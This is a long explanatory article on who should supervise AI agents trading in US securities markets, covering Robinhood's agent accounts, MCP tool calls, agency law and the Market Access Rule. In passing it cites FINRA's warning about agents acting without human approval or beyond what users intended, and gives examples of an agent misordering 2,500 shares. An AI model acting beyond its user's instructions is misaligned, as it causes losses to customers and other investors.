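# Who should supervise AI agents that trade in regulated financial markets

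## How an order reaches the market and who answers for it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks without a person directing each step. A trading agent reads prices and news, picks a stock, and sends a buy or sell order to a live account. Professional trading firms have run automated programs for decades, under rules that require them to control what the programs do. Ordinary investors got something comparable only recently. On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood (2026) launched a service that lets customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a separate account. The service initially covered only shares, and its terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent buys or sells. By July, lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about the safety of such trading, according to Finder's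 *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

Who could supervise an agent like this depends on who can see its orders and who can stop them. The easiest way to find out is to trace one order placed by hand.

### One order, placed by hand

*How Online Stock Trading Works*, an investor guide from FINRA, gives the example of a customer who taps a button to buy 25 shares of XYZ Inc. at $10 each. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under SEC oversight.

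An order goes first to a broker, a registered firm that takes customers' orders and sends them to market. The broker checks the order against its own legal duties and policies and can refuse it. For orders bound for an exchange, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires automatic checks. If the broker accepts the order, it either fills the order itself or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a private venue where buyers and sellers meet), or a wholesaler, which often trades from its own inventory.

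The broker also has to look for a good price. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* requires "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favorable as conditions allow. This duty may soon matter more. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal from June, would abolish a 2005 rule that obliges trading venues to guard against filling orders at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. The SEC argues that markets are now so fast and well connected that the broker's duty no longer needs this backstop. With or without the 2005 rule, a broker can meet the duty even if XYZ is a terrible stock, because the duty concerns only the price.

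Brokers often rely on a second firm, the clearing firm, which checks that the buyer's and seller's records agree and moves the shares and cash within one business day. Robinhood's *The Life of a Trade* (2021) explains that the company's customer-facing broker, Robinhood Financial, hands each order to an affiliated clearing firm, Robinhood Securities, which also chooses where to send it. FINRA's *4311. Carrying Agreements* governs the contracts between the two kinds of firm, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-26* traces the rule to older ones meant to allocate functions and responsibilities clearly to one firm or the other. These contracts bind brokers, and a company whose AI model picked the trade is not a party to them.

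Orders are often filled off-exchange. According to Robinhood Financial's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026), five off-exchange market makers took about 95% of its customers' orders in S&P 500 stocks in April 2026, with Virtu Americas taking 35% and Citadel Securities 27%. These figures exclude orders for a dollar amount or a fraction of a share, some of which the clearing firm fills itself. Across the whole US market, off-exchange venues handled 51% of share volume in 2025, according to the exchange operator MEMX's *Year in Review*, and 48.9% in April 2026, according to Virtu (2026). Controls placed only at exchanges therefore miss about half of US share volume and nearly all trading by an ordinary Robinhood customer.

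The market maker learns very little about the customer. It gets an order for 25 shares of XYZ and, if it asks, the clearing firm's assurance that the order comes from a retail investor, as Robinhood Securities' *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) explains. It cannot tell from retail status whether a person or a program chose the trade. An exchange can halt trading in a stock, which may leave the order unfilled, but it cannot see whether this customer can afford the trade.

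Market makers also pay for these orders. Robinhood Securities receives 12.35% of the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, on shares traded in regular hours, and passes 80% of its revenue from market makers to Robinhood Financial. Robinhood says the payments do not interfere with its pursuit of the best price. That may be true, but the broker still earns more when its customers, or their agents, trade more. This is a reason not to leave supervision entirely to the broker's goodwill.

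### The same order, placed by an agent

An AI agent can replace the customer's tap. The agent consists of a model, instructions and tools. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, including text that names the next step to take. The instructions are whatever the customer typed, plus anything the software's maker added. The tools are functions in outside services that the model can call, such as one that fetches a price. Software runs the model in a loop, in which it processes the instructions, selects a tool, processes the result and selects again until the task is finished. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier sessions.

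Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, distinguish AI agents from older trading algorithms, which execute a predetermined strategy by fixed rules. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, makes the same distinction in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, writing that AI agents can act "without predefined rules or logic programming". In practice the distinction is blurry, and the sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* fall on both sides of it. One has the agent buy $100 of a stock whenever it drops 2% or more in a day. A programmer could write that as a fixed rule, and a supervisor could read the rule and predict every order. Another has the agent go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, and nobody can tell from that instruction what the agent will buy.

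The agent reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the customer uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude Desktop, and it keeps the conversation and controls permissions. Each client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The server is the outside service, in this case the broker's.

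An order then takes a few messages, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes. The client asks the server which tools it offers, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the server its name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for checking the portfolio and fetching quotes, as well as review_equity_order, which simulates an order and returns warnings, and place_equity_order, which places the order. The XYZ purchase is a single call to place_equity_order. Reviewing and placing are separate tools and the model chooses which to call, so the warnings help only if the agent runs the simulation and the model acts on the result.

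An agent whose order is refused can send a changed one seconds later, whereas a person might give up or call the broker. Under MCP, when a server rejects a request because of a bad value or a business rule, the client should pass the error to the model so that the model can correct the request and try again.

Under the standard, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the power to deny a tool call, but in documents of this kind "should" marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation. The server must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. MCP thus requires mechanical checks on the broker's side and leaves human approval to the application's maker and the customer. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (April 2026), the finance researcher Hui Gong judged "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents working as supervised co-pilots inside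 human decision processes. Robinhood's launch a month later made human supervision optional, since customers can instruct an agent to trade without asking for confirmation.

Once the broker's server accepts the order, it can follow the usual path to a market maker, but how much anyone can learn about it has changed. MCP is designed to give servers only the context they need, so the full conversation stays with the host and no server can look into another. The broker sees the order to buy 25 shares of XYZ and the agent's earlier requests for quotes and balances, which make a partial trail. It does not see the customer's instructions, the news article the model read through another service, or the model's reasoning.

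A broker doesn't know why a customer's agent places an order, just as it never knew why customers placed their own. But customers who place their own orders know the reasons for the trades they answer for, while an agent's reasons are in a log that the customer may never open. Ruppert also warns that agents' long chains of reasoning can be hard to trace or explain.

### Whose decision it was

Securities law sorts accounts by who makes the investment decisions. In a self-directed account the customer makes them and the broker only carries them out. In a discretionary account the customer has authorized someone else, usually a professional, to buy and sell without asking each time. (Brokers also use "discretion" in a narrower sense. Robinhood Financial treats an order for a dollar amount as one that gives it discretion over price and timing, but the customer has still chosen the stock.)

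Advising a client on what to buy is also distinct from executing an order. An investment adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest with care and loyalty. A broker that only executes orders owes much less. Robinhood's group includes both a broker, Robinhood Financial, which takes customers' orders, and a registered adviser, Robinhood Asset Management, which manages portfolios. If the adviser picks XYZ for a client, it answers for the choice. If the client's own AI agent picks XYZ, Robinhood says "all investment decisions are yours" and classes the agent account as self-directed.

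There is a decent case for that label, since the customer chose the agent, wrote the instructions and can disconnect it at any time, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet becomes an adviser when an investor follows its output. But Robinhood itself describes the product as a way "to automate investment decisions", and a customer who has waived confirmation may learn of a purchase only afterwards. The disagreement is about whether choosing an agent amounts to choosing its trades. It more or less does when the instruction is to buy after every 2% drop. With the supply-chain portfolio, the account works like a discretionary one, except that no professional owes the customer a duty of care.

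### Deciding, losing, being punished and supervising

People arguing about AI agents often confuse four different things. Suppose a customer wants 25 shares of XYZ, but the agent misreads the request and orders 2,500. If the price then falls by a dollar, the loss is $2,500 instead of $25.

In the everyday sense, the agent's model makes the decision to trade, but under the terms of a self-directed account, the customer does. The contract determines who bears the loss, and Robinhood's terms put it on the customer. Punishment is a separate matter because regulators punish breaches of rules, and a bad trade is not a breach. Orders meant to mislead other traders about demand are illegal even when they make money.

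Supervision is a continuing duty to set rules for an activity, monitor it, and act on the findings. It begins before the first order and applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Regulators can fine a US broker for poor supervision even if the broker lost nothing on a trade.

A customer with $25,000 at stake has a strong reason to watch the agent, which is the usual argument that the customer's liability is enough. But the customer may not be able to watch it effectively. Robinhood makes its customers responsible for monitoring their positions and for "ensuring the agent is operating as intended", and in the same notice it warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The customer also has a financial reason to watch only for losses in their own account. If the agent's orders move a price and strangers lose money, the customer may not notice.

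### What there is to supervise

A supervisor could look at the agent's strategy, its orders, or the market as a whole. Judging the strategy, meaning what the agent is trying to do and how, requires access to its instructions and reasoning. The customer has that access through the host, and the AI company may have some of it. Orders are easier to judge because a broker can automatically check each one's size, price and time without knowing the agent's reasoning.

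Supervising the market as a whole is a separate task because orders that are harmless one by one can do damage together. Suppose ten thousand customers have agents that run on the same model. A headline appears, and every agent sells 25 shares of XYZ within a few seconds. Each strategy is defensible and each order would pass any sensible check, but together the orders total 250,000 shares. Gong argues that AI's effect on financial stability depends less on how capable the models are than on how similar and tightly connected they are, and how much of their behavior supervisors can observe. His market model is stylized and his data test only one small part of it, so this is still a reasoned conjecture. Even so, only a party that can see orders across many brokers could catch the XYZ sell-off as it happened.

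In the United States, the SEC oversees the securities markets, FINRA supervises brokers, and the exchanges police trading on their own venues. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Britain's counterpart to these regulators is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the European Union, national regulators supervise the markets, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them.

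These bodies already have rules to work from. FINRA describes its rules as technology neutral and reminds brokers that they continue to apply when member firms use generative AI. That wording fits agent accounts poorly, because the customer uses the AI and the member firm supplies the account and the connection. InvestmentNews, in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, reported that supervision, limits on an agent's authority and good logs were becoming baseline expectations, although formal rule changes had yet to appear. These expectations also concern agents that firms run themselves.

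When a customer's own AI agent trades with real money, who should have to set its limits, monitor it and stop it when it goes wrong: the customer, the broker, the company that built the AI, or a regulator?

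## Agent accounts in which the customer carries all the risk

Robinhood makes the customer responsible for supervising the agent. The company supplies an account, a few controls and ongoing alerts, and its terms leave everything else, including the losses, to the customer. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what the customer can see and do, and partly on how much of the contract would hold up in a dispute.

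### Inside an agent account

A customer must already have an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing to open an agent account. The customer links an AI application such as ChatGPT or Claude to Robinhood's server, opens the new account on a desktop computer, and moves money into it. The agent can trade only in that account. A customer with $50,000 in the main account and $2,000 in the agent account can therefore lose only the $2,000 to a runaway agent, provided the agent isn't trading with borrowed money.

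The separation protects the customer's money but not their information. Robinhood gives a connected agent read access to all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and past orders. Some of this access is useful, because an agent can't warn a customer about owning too many chip stocks without seeing the whole portfolio. But the data passes to the AI company, whose terms then govern it, and disconnecting the agent later doesn't retrieve the data.

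In June Robinhood accepted only "long" share orders from agents, so an agent could buy shares and sell the ones it held but could not bet on a price falling. By mid-November, according to Finder, agents could also trade crypto and options, though not options strategies that combine several contracts. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date, and it can lose all its value in days while the share barely moves. A customer whose agent buys options outright can still lose no more than $2,000, but the agent can lose it much sooner than with shares.

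Customers get a push notification for every trade and can follow gains and losses in a live feed, but both cover only trades that have already happened. Approval before a trade has been less consistently available. On the day Robinhood launched agent accounts, it also launched a credit card for agents and let customers require their approval for every purchase. For trades, it promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". In November, Robinhood was still rolling out an approval setting for outside agents. Customers without it could tell the agent to ask first, but had to rely on the model to follow that instruction.

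### How much agents trade

Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by September 29, four months after the launch. By mid-November, about 200,000 customers had opened them, and the accounts had made more than $1.6 billion in trades, according to Robinhood figures reported by Finder. These customers are less than 1% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million, and trading since May averages about $8,000 per account. Some accounts have presumably never been used, so the average for active ones is higher.

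Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, and most of the tools fetch a price, look up a balance or check on an order. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported this as agents "transacting" that often. If every use were a trade, one day's trades would average about $53 even if they made up the whole $1.6 billion, with nothing left for the other five months. Each agent account probably makes something like 200 tool calls a day, nearly all of them lookups. Robinhood receives every call, so it has a fairly rich record of how each agent behaves.

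### What Robinhood takes on and what it keeps

Robinhood states in its launch notice that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer agrees to "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood also declines to guarantee that an agent's output is accurate, complete or suitable.

The disclaimer is accurate if it means only that Robinhood did not build ChatGPT and cannot inspect the model behind it. If it means that the company does not look at what agents do in its accounts, it conflicts with another part of the same notice. Robinhood promises there that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare that with what the agent did. It does not explain how. Under MCP, Robinhood would normally see the agent's tool calls but not the customer's request behind them. Either Robinhood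 receives more of the customer's instructions than the protocol implies, or its support team can review less than it promises.

Robinhood also keeps the power to stop a customer from trading. After it blocked purchases of GameStop and several other stocks in January 2021, it defended itself in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren by quoting its December 2020 customer agreement, which let it restrict trading "at any time, in its sole discretion and without prior notice". Brokers have good reason to include such clauses, since they sometimes have to refuse orders to comply with the law or manage risk. A clause like that would let Robinhood cut off an agent whenever it chose, but would not require it to. Robinhood's agent terms give it this power without a duty to supervise the agent.

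### The agent inside the app

The terms become harder to defend when Robinhood supplies the agent. In September it announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the Robinhood app. Robinhood had described the May product as for "tech-savvy customers", but it described the new one as open to anyone, "regardless of their familiarity with AI". The customer names the agent, opens an agent account and picks a model. The demonstration Roberts saw offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Trade approvals are on by default, but the customer can switch them off.

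Robinhood offers add-on data and tools for these agents from companies such as Nasdaq, mostly for $5 to $30 a month. It has also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, overnight if the customer likes. In late October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as coming soon.

That page includes the same no-supervision disclaimer, but it refers to "third-party AI agents" that customers connect. Finder takes it to cover the in-app agents as well. That reading is doubtful, or at least would make the disclaimer untrue. Robinhood chose which models to offer, built the tools and runs the interface. Although it does not control how OpenAI trains a model, it controls most of the system between the model and the customer's money.

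In February 2026, Robinhood published terms for an earlier product, Cortex Assistant, a chatbot that could prepare an order from a paying subscriber's typed or spoken request. The customer had to review the details and tap a button to place the order, and could place only one order per conversation. Robinhood stated that the assistant was not an adviser and made no recommendations, and that customers were solely responsible for checking its answers. This was fair because a person approved every order. The in-app agent keeps this arrangement only while the customer leaves approvals on.

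Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* goes further, but it is a pre-release document for employees testing the in-app agent, and the terms for customers may differ. Testers could schedule automated tasks to run as often as every minute. They accepted responsibility for any manipulative trading pattern the agent produced, "regardless of whether you intended it". Switching the agent off would not cancel orders it had already sent. Robinhood described the agent as a "first-party experience" but disclaimed its output in the same paragraph, saying that another company's model generated the text.

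The employee agreement also suggests that Robinhood can know what the agent is doing. Under it, Robinhood logs every prompt, output and action, partly to monitor compliance, and testers may install only the add-on packs it has approved. If the customer version works the same way, Robinhood can check whether an order matches the customer's instruction.

The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA's 2026 supervisory report warned of agents that act without human approval or go beyond what a user intended. FINRA recommended that brokers add safeguards, track what agents do, and decide where people need to oversee them. This advice is a poor fit for outside agents, but a broker can hardly make that objection about an agent it offers in its own app.

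### How other brokers have arranged it

Other firms have divided the work differently. Roberts lists eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents. Finder includes Webull in that group but describes Public and SoFi as keeping the AI inside their own apps. The two accounts conflict on Public, possibly just because its product changed between them.

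Webull lets agents trade more kinds of assets than Robinhood does, including futures and event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. A futures trader deposits a fraction of a contract's value and can lose more than the deposit, so a customer's losses may exceed the money set aside. SoFi's Composer is more cautious and carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed.

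Making the customer answerable fits Composer well, because the customer approved the strategy that produces the trades. It fits much less well when the customer gives an agent an open-ended instruction, especially if the agent can trade futures.

### Whether the order is the customer's own act

Under Robinhood's terms, an agent's decisions belong to the customer, and a court would probably reach much the same result without them. The law of agency covers cases in which one person acts for another. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute that US courts often follow, requires both parties to be persons, so software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in a way nobody foresaw. On this view, a customer whose AI agent orders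 2,500 shares of XYZ instead of 25 has legally ordered 2,500 shares.

The result would be similar with a human assistant, except that the customer would have a remedy. An assistant told to buy 25 shares has no actual authority to buy 2,500, but the broker can usually still hold the customer to the trade, because the customer gave the broker reason to believe that the assistant could place orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The customer can then sue the assistant for going beyond the instructions. A customer whose AI agent makes the same mistake has no such claim against the agent, which owes no duties and has no money. The customer could try the company that made the model, but such companies commonly limit their liability in their terms.

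A broker also cannot rely on apparent authority when it knows, or has reason to know, that the assistant is exceeding the customer's instructions. A broker that receives only an order for 2,500 shares has no such reason. But if the assistant is built into the broker's app, the company's servers may hold the message "buy 25 shares of XYZ" and, a second later, the order for 2,500. A lawyer for the customer would argue by analogy that the broker had reason to know. The broker would reply that nobody reads the logs in real time and that an entry in a database is not knowledge. Courts have not settled how this rule applies to AI agents, and the *Restatement* qualifies its own comment on programs with the words "at present".

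A Singapore case suggests how courts elsewhere may approach disputes over AI agents' trades. In 2017 a trading program run by B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin on Quoine, a crypto exchange, at about 250 times the going rate, after a fault at Quoine left few other orders on the market. Quoine reversed the trades, and the country's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the software only followed fixed rules. That test is hard to apply to an agent whose orders nobody wrote in advance, but the outcome suggests that customers may not be able to rely on a court to undo a machine's mistake.

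The other case is about a company's own chatbot. Air Canada's website assistant wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim and doesn't bind US courts, but the reasoning is relevant to Robinhood's position that an in-app agent's words are not Robinhood's because they come from a third party's model.

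### What a customer cannot sign away

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US statute on securities trading, voids any contract term that binds a person to "waive compliance with any provision" of the Act or the SEC's rules under it. Since 2010 the ban has also covered waivers of rules set by industry bodies such as FINRA. A customer therefore cannot release a broker from a duty the Act imposes, even by explicit agreement.

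The Supreme Court defined the reach of section 29(a) in *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987). Eugene and Julia McMahon accused their broker of fraud, including trading their accounts excessively to earn commissions. Their customer agreements required disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court. The McMahons argued that section 29(a) voided this requirement, because the Exchange Act gives federal courts jurisdiction over such claims. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that section 29(a) bars only "waiver of the substantive obligations imposed by the Exchange Act". Customers can therefore waive the right to go to court, provided that arbitration can adequately protect their rights. The dissenters doubted that it could, and thought the Court had given up a protection that Congress meant investors to have.

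Robinhood's agreements for Cortex Assistant and for the employee test both send disputes to arbitration, and after *McMahon* a customer has little chance of avoiding it. The assumption of risk is more complicated because Section 29(a) only preserves existing duties. If no rule requires a broker to judge whether a self-directed customer's trades are wise, a customer who accepts the risk of unwise trades has waived nothing and bears the loss on a badly chosen stock. But where a rule does require something of the broker, such as an automatic check on an order's size, the customer's promise to bear all risk is no defense to a regulator if the check was missing.

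A clause in the pre-release employee agreement may cross this line. When the agent trades without approval, the tester may not see information normally shown with an order, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law", and the tester agrees that this gives them no legal claim. If a securities rule requires a disclosure, section 29(a) would likely void that part of the promise. Robinhood's lawyers evidently anticipated this, because they limited Robinhood's release from liability "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Such wording helps keep a clause from being void, but customers have to find out for themselves what the law permits, which few will do.

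Advice is a more likely basis for a legal dispute. Since 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required a broker that recommends a trade to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest. A broker can't avoid this duty by stating that its messages are not recommendations, because regulators look at what the message contained, how closely it fitted the customer, and whether it amounted to a call to act. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. That comparison is fair for an outside agent. It is weaker for an in-app agent that has read the customer's portfolio, proposes 25 shares of XYZ and then offers to buy them, especially since Robinhood, unlike most friends, earns money when the trade goes through. Robinhood can answer that the customer started the conversation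 and that OpenAI's or Anthropic's model wrote the proposal. Roberts judged it unclear who would be legally liable, which is right for the in-app agent.

Even a customer with a good argument may struggle to use it. Courts have generally refused to let customers sue directly over breaches of FINRA's rules, so many of the duties that section 29(a) preserves are for regulators to enforce. Arbitrators have more latitude, and FINRA forbids brokers to limit arbitrators' awards in arbitration agreements. But under the Cortex agreement, a dissatisfied customer's "sole remedy" is to stop using the product, unless the main customer agreement provides another. That wording may deter customers from bringing claims that the law allows.

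### The case for leaving it to the customer

The best argument for Robinhood's arrangement is that the realistic alternatives could be worse. Some customers were already connecting agents to brokerage accounts through what Robinhood calls "workarounds or unofficial APIs", connections the broker never approved. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password can reach all the money in the account, and the broker may not be able to tell its orders from the customer's. An agent account limits the money the agent can reach and labels its orders. If regulators made brokers responsible for every outside agent, many brokers would refuse them or allow only their own, and the most determined customers would go back to the workarounds.

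The arrangement also has precedent, since customers have been running their own trading programs for two decades or more. MetaTrader, a platform popular with amateur currency traders, has let them automate their strategies since the 2000s, and brokers did not have to vet each customer's code. Adults may put $2,000 into a single speculative stock on a friend's tip, and no one has to talk them out of it. It's fair to ask why anyone else should be concerned if they lose the same $2,000 through an AI agent.

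These points are persuasive for the people who connected their own agents in May, but less so for the customers Robinhood is now pursuing. An amateur who automated a currency strategy had usually written or chosen the rules, and could test them against past prices before risking money. The in-app agent is for people who may never have used AI. In the September announcement, a Robinhood vice president told both experts and beginners that "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood". A firm that recruits beginners this way can't easily rely on their having understood and accepted the risks.

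The free-choice argument also applies only to the customer's own losses. If many agents sell at once, as in the XYZ sell-off, the other investors who lose money have not agreed to take that risk.

Robinhood's strongest argument is that it cannot see inside an outside agent's model. A broker could not sensibly promise that ChatGPT will pick good stocks, and a rule requiring that promise would end the service. But US law has long required brokers to check customers' orders without knowing the reasons behind them.

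## What a broker must check before and after an order

In the United States, two rules set most of these requirements. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business as a whole, and the SEC's Market Access Rule requires it to run particular checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Under section 29(a), a customer's promise to bear all risk does not release the broker from either rule. Both rules predate AI agents and cover some parts of an agent's trading much better than others.

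### The general duty to supervise

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, summarizes Rule 3110 as requiring a "reasonably designed" supervisory system that suits the firm's business. A broker must write procedures for each type of business it conducts and make a registered principal, a manager who has passed a supervisor's exam, responsible for each. It must also assign every registered employee to a supervisor and inspect its own offices on a regular schedule. A principal must review the firm's trades and record the review in writing. Nobody could read every trade at a firm of Robinhood's size, and FINRA lets brokers concentrate on the riskier ones, which they usually find with software.

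FINRA can charge a firm under Rule 3110 for having an inadequate supervisory system even if nobody has broken any other rule. The SEC can charge a firm with failure to supervise under the Exchange Act only if someone subject to the firm's supervision broke the securities laws and the firm failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm has a defense if it followed procedures that could reasonably have been expected to catch the violation.

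Both charges are mainly about a firm's own people. A customer trading from home is not under the broker's supervision in this sense, and an AI agent isn't a person at all, so a regulator would struggle to charge Robinhood with failing to supervise ChatGPT. But the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the Market Access Rule, quotes FINRA's position that a broker must "control, monitor and supervise" every order it handles as broker of record, even one that a customer enters. FINRA took that position in a comment letter, under the predecessors of Rule 3110, and the argument at the time was about professional trading firms. Still, the wording is broad enough to cover a retail customer's order for 25 shares of XYZ. If FINRA still holds to it, Robinhood may have to supervise the orders that agents place, even if, as its notice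 says, it does not supervise the agents themselves.

### Before the order reaches an exchange

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 to end a practice known as naked access. Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so other trading firms need to use a broker's identifier to trade there. Some brokers lent theirs out and let the orders reach the exchange without checking them. The SEC illustrated the danger with an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

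The rule therefore requires pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. These must be hard blocks that stop the order outright. Under the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the staff's views and not the Commission's, a broker may not let a bad order through and then try to cancel it. A warning that the customer or the agent can ignore wouldn't satisfy the rule either, so the warnings from Robinhood's order-simulation tool cannot serve as the control.

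One financial control is a limit on each customer's total exposure. The broker sets it based on the customer's finances and trading patterns, and records its reasons. Open orders count towards the limit as well as completed trades. Suppose an agent's account holds $2,000 and the limit is the same amount. The agent sends an exchange repeated orders to buy 25 shares of XYZ at $10. Each order is worth $250, so eight use up the limit, and the broker must reject the ninth even if the first eight are still waiting for a seller. Brokers may count open orders at less than full value if they have a sound model of how many will turn into trades, which mostly helps professionals who cancel many of their orders. A broker may also raise a limit after a customer hits it, but must document why.

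Other controls are meant to catch mistakes. The broker must reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC gives the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. It also meant the controls to catch software faults like the one that made the trading firm Knight Capital flood the market with unintended orders in 2012. For AI agents, the duplicate check may matter most, because an agent that gets no clear answer from the broker's server may send the order again.

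The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but does not set numbers. The SEC told brokers to consider the type of customer and the customer's trading patterns and past orders when deciding what looks like a duplicate. A new agent account has no past orders, and the customer's own trading by hand is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Size limits have a similar problem. If an account holds $2,000, the money limit stops an agent that orders 2,500 shares of XYZ instead of 25. If the account holds $30,000, the $25,000 order is unremarkable for any broker, and only a size limit fitted to that customer would stop it. The SEC has penalized Merrill Lynch for setting limits too high to stop errors, but those errors were large enough to move prices.

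The broker also has to block orders that would be illegal to enter, such as an order for a stock in which the exchange has halted trading, and orders for anything the customer may not trade. It must limit access to "persons and accounts" that it has approved. The SEC expected brokers to vet the people who would use their systems and verify their identity, partly so that only properly trained staff would enter orders. An agent account probably meets the rule's literal wording, since the broker approved the account and the customer logged in to connect the agent. But nobody has vetted the model choosing the trades, and the customer can quickly switch to another one. The rule's text doesn't settle whether that matters.

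The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade, and the SEC expects them to be able to tell which customer the trade belongs to. They can check it for manipulation later, as long as they do so in a timely fashion, depending on the circumstances.

### Who may hold the controls

For AI agents, the most important requirement is that these controls be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Several trading firms objected in 2010 that their own risk software could be just as good as a broker's. In some cases they may have been right, since a firm usually understands its own strategy best. The SEC kept the requirement because customers who built the controls would "in effect, police themselves". A customer can add stricter limits, but the broker can't rely on them.

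Other commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could apply the same checks to every order it received. The SEC kept the duty on brokers. They may use tools from an exchange or a software company, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer, the broker alone can adjust the settings, and the broker has done its own research into whether the tools work.

A customer may tell an AI agent never to spend more than $200 on one stock, and OpenAI may train its models to be careful with money. Neither can replace the broker's own limits, because the broker can't adjust the instruction or the training. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for ensuring that the agent works as intended. That is fine as a contract between the two of them, but it wouldn't satisfy the Market Access Rule.

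At least once a year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Some firms asked to let a compliance officer sign instead, and the SEC refused. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance drawn from its examinations of brokers, treats periodic testing as the basis for the certificate. The review must also consider changes in the broker's business. The SEC assumed in 2010 that a broker with only retail customers might need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. A retail broker that now lets software trade all day has changed its business, so the existing rule already requires it to review limits that worked for people placing orders on their phones.

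### Whoever or whatever decided

The Market Access Rule covers a self-directed customer's orders. Some firms asked the SEC to limit it to naked access, but the SEC also applied it to ordinary brokerage for individuals. According to SEC staff, it applies to "all orders", whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them from pre-programmed instructions. An AI agent fits neither description very well, but "all" very likely includes its orders. Robinhood's *RHF Use and Risk Disclosures* make customers solely responsible for orders based on their own decisions or those of an authorized "representative or agent". That divides responsibility between Robinhood and the customer but doesn't change which orders need checking.

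The rule applies to orders that go to an exchange or an alternative trading system. SEC staff have said that a broker need not count an order towards the customer's limit if it goes to an off-exchange market maker, which is where Robinhood sends nearly all of its customers' orders in large stocks. The legal requirement for a money limit may therefore not cover most of the shares that Robinhood's agents buy. This gap matters less in practice because a broker is liable if a customer can't pay for a trade, so it has its own reason to check the balance before every order, whatever the route. But that reason doesn't extend to an order that the customer can afford and never wanted.

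The rule also applies only to brokers with direct access to an exchange, so it does not cover a broker that reaches exchanges solely through another. Robinhood Financial may well be such a broker, since its affiliate Robinhood Securities routes the orders. When a firm with access takes orders from other brokers, SEC staff treat those brokers, not their investors, as the firm's customers. The firm may then set one limit for each broker and accept that broker's assurance that it has limits for individual investors. A single runaway agent would never trigger a limit that covers thousands of people. It is less clear that a clearing firm that holds each investor's account could also set just one limit per broker.

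Whether the rule applies also depends on the product an agent trades. Listed options trade only on exchanges, so the rule covers every order for them through whichever broker sends it to the exchange. The rule does not apply to futures, which Webull's customers can let their agents trade, or to cryptocurrencies that are not securities.

### Wedbush

Wedbush Securities, a broker in Los Angeles, broke most of these requirements at once. It sold market access to trading firms, some with thousands of overseas traders whom the SEC (2014) called "essentially anonymous". The SEC brought charges in June 2014, alleging that most of Wedbush's market access customers sent orders directly to US trading venues through platforms that Wedbush did not directly and exclusively control. Exchanges had asked a senior manager about possible violations, and she had not done enough about them.

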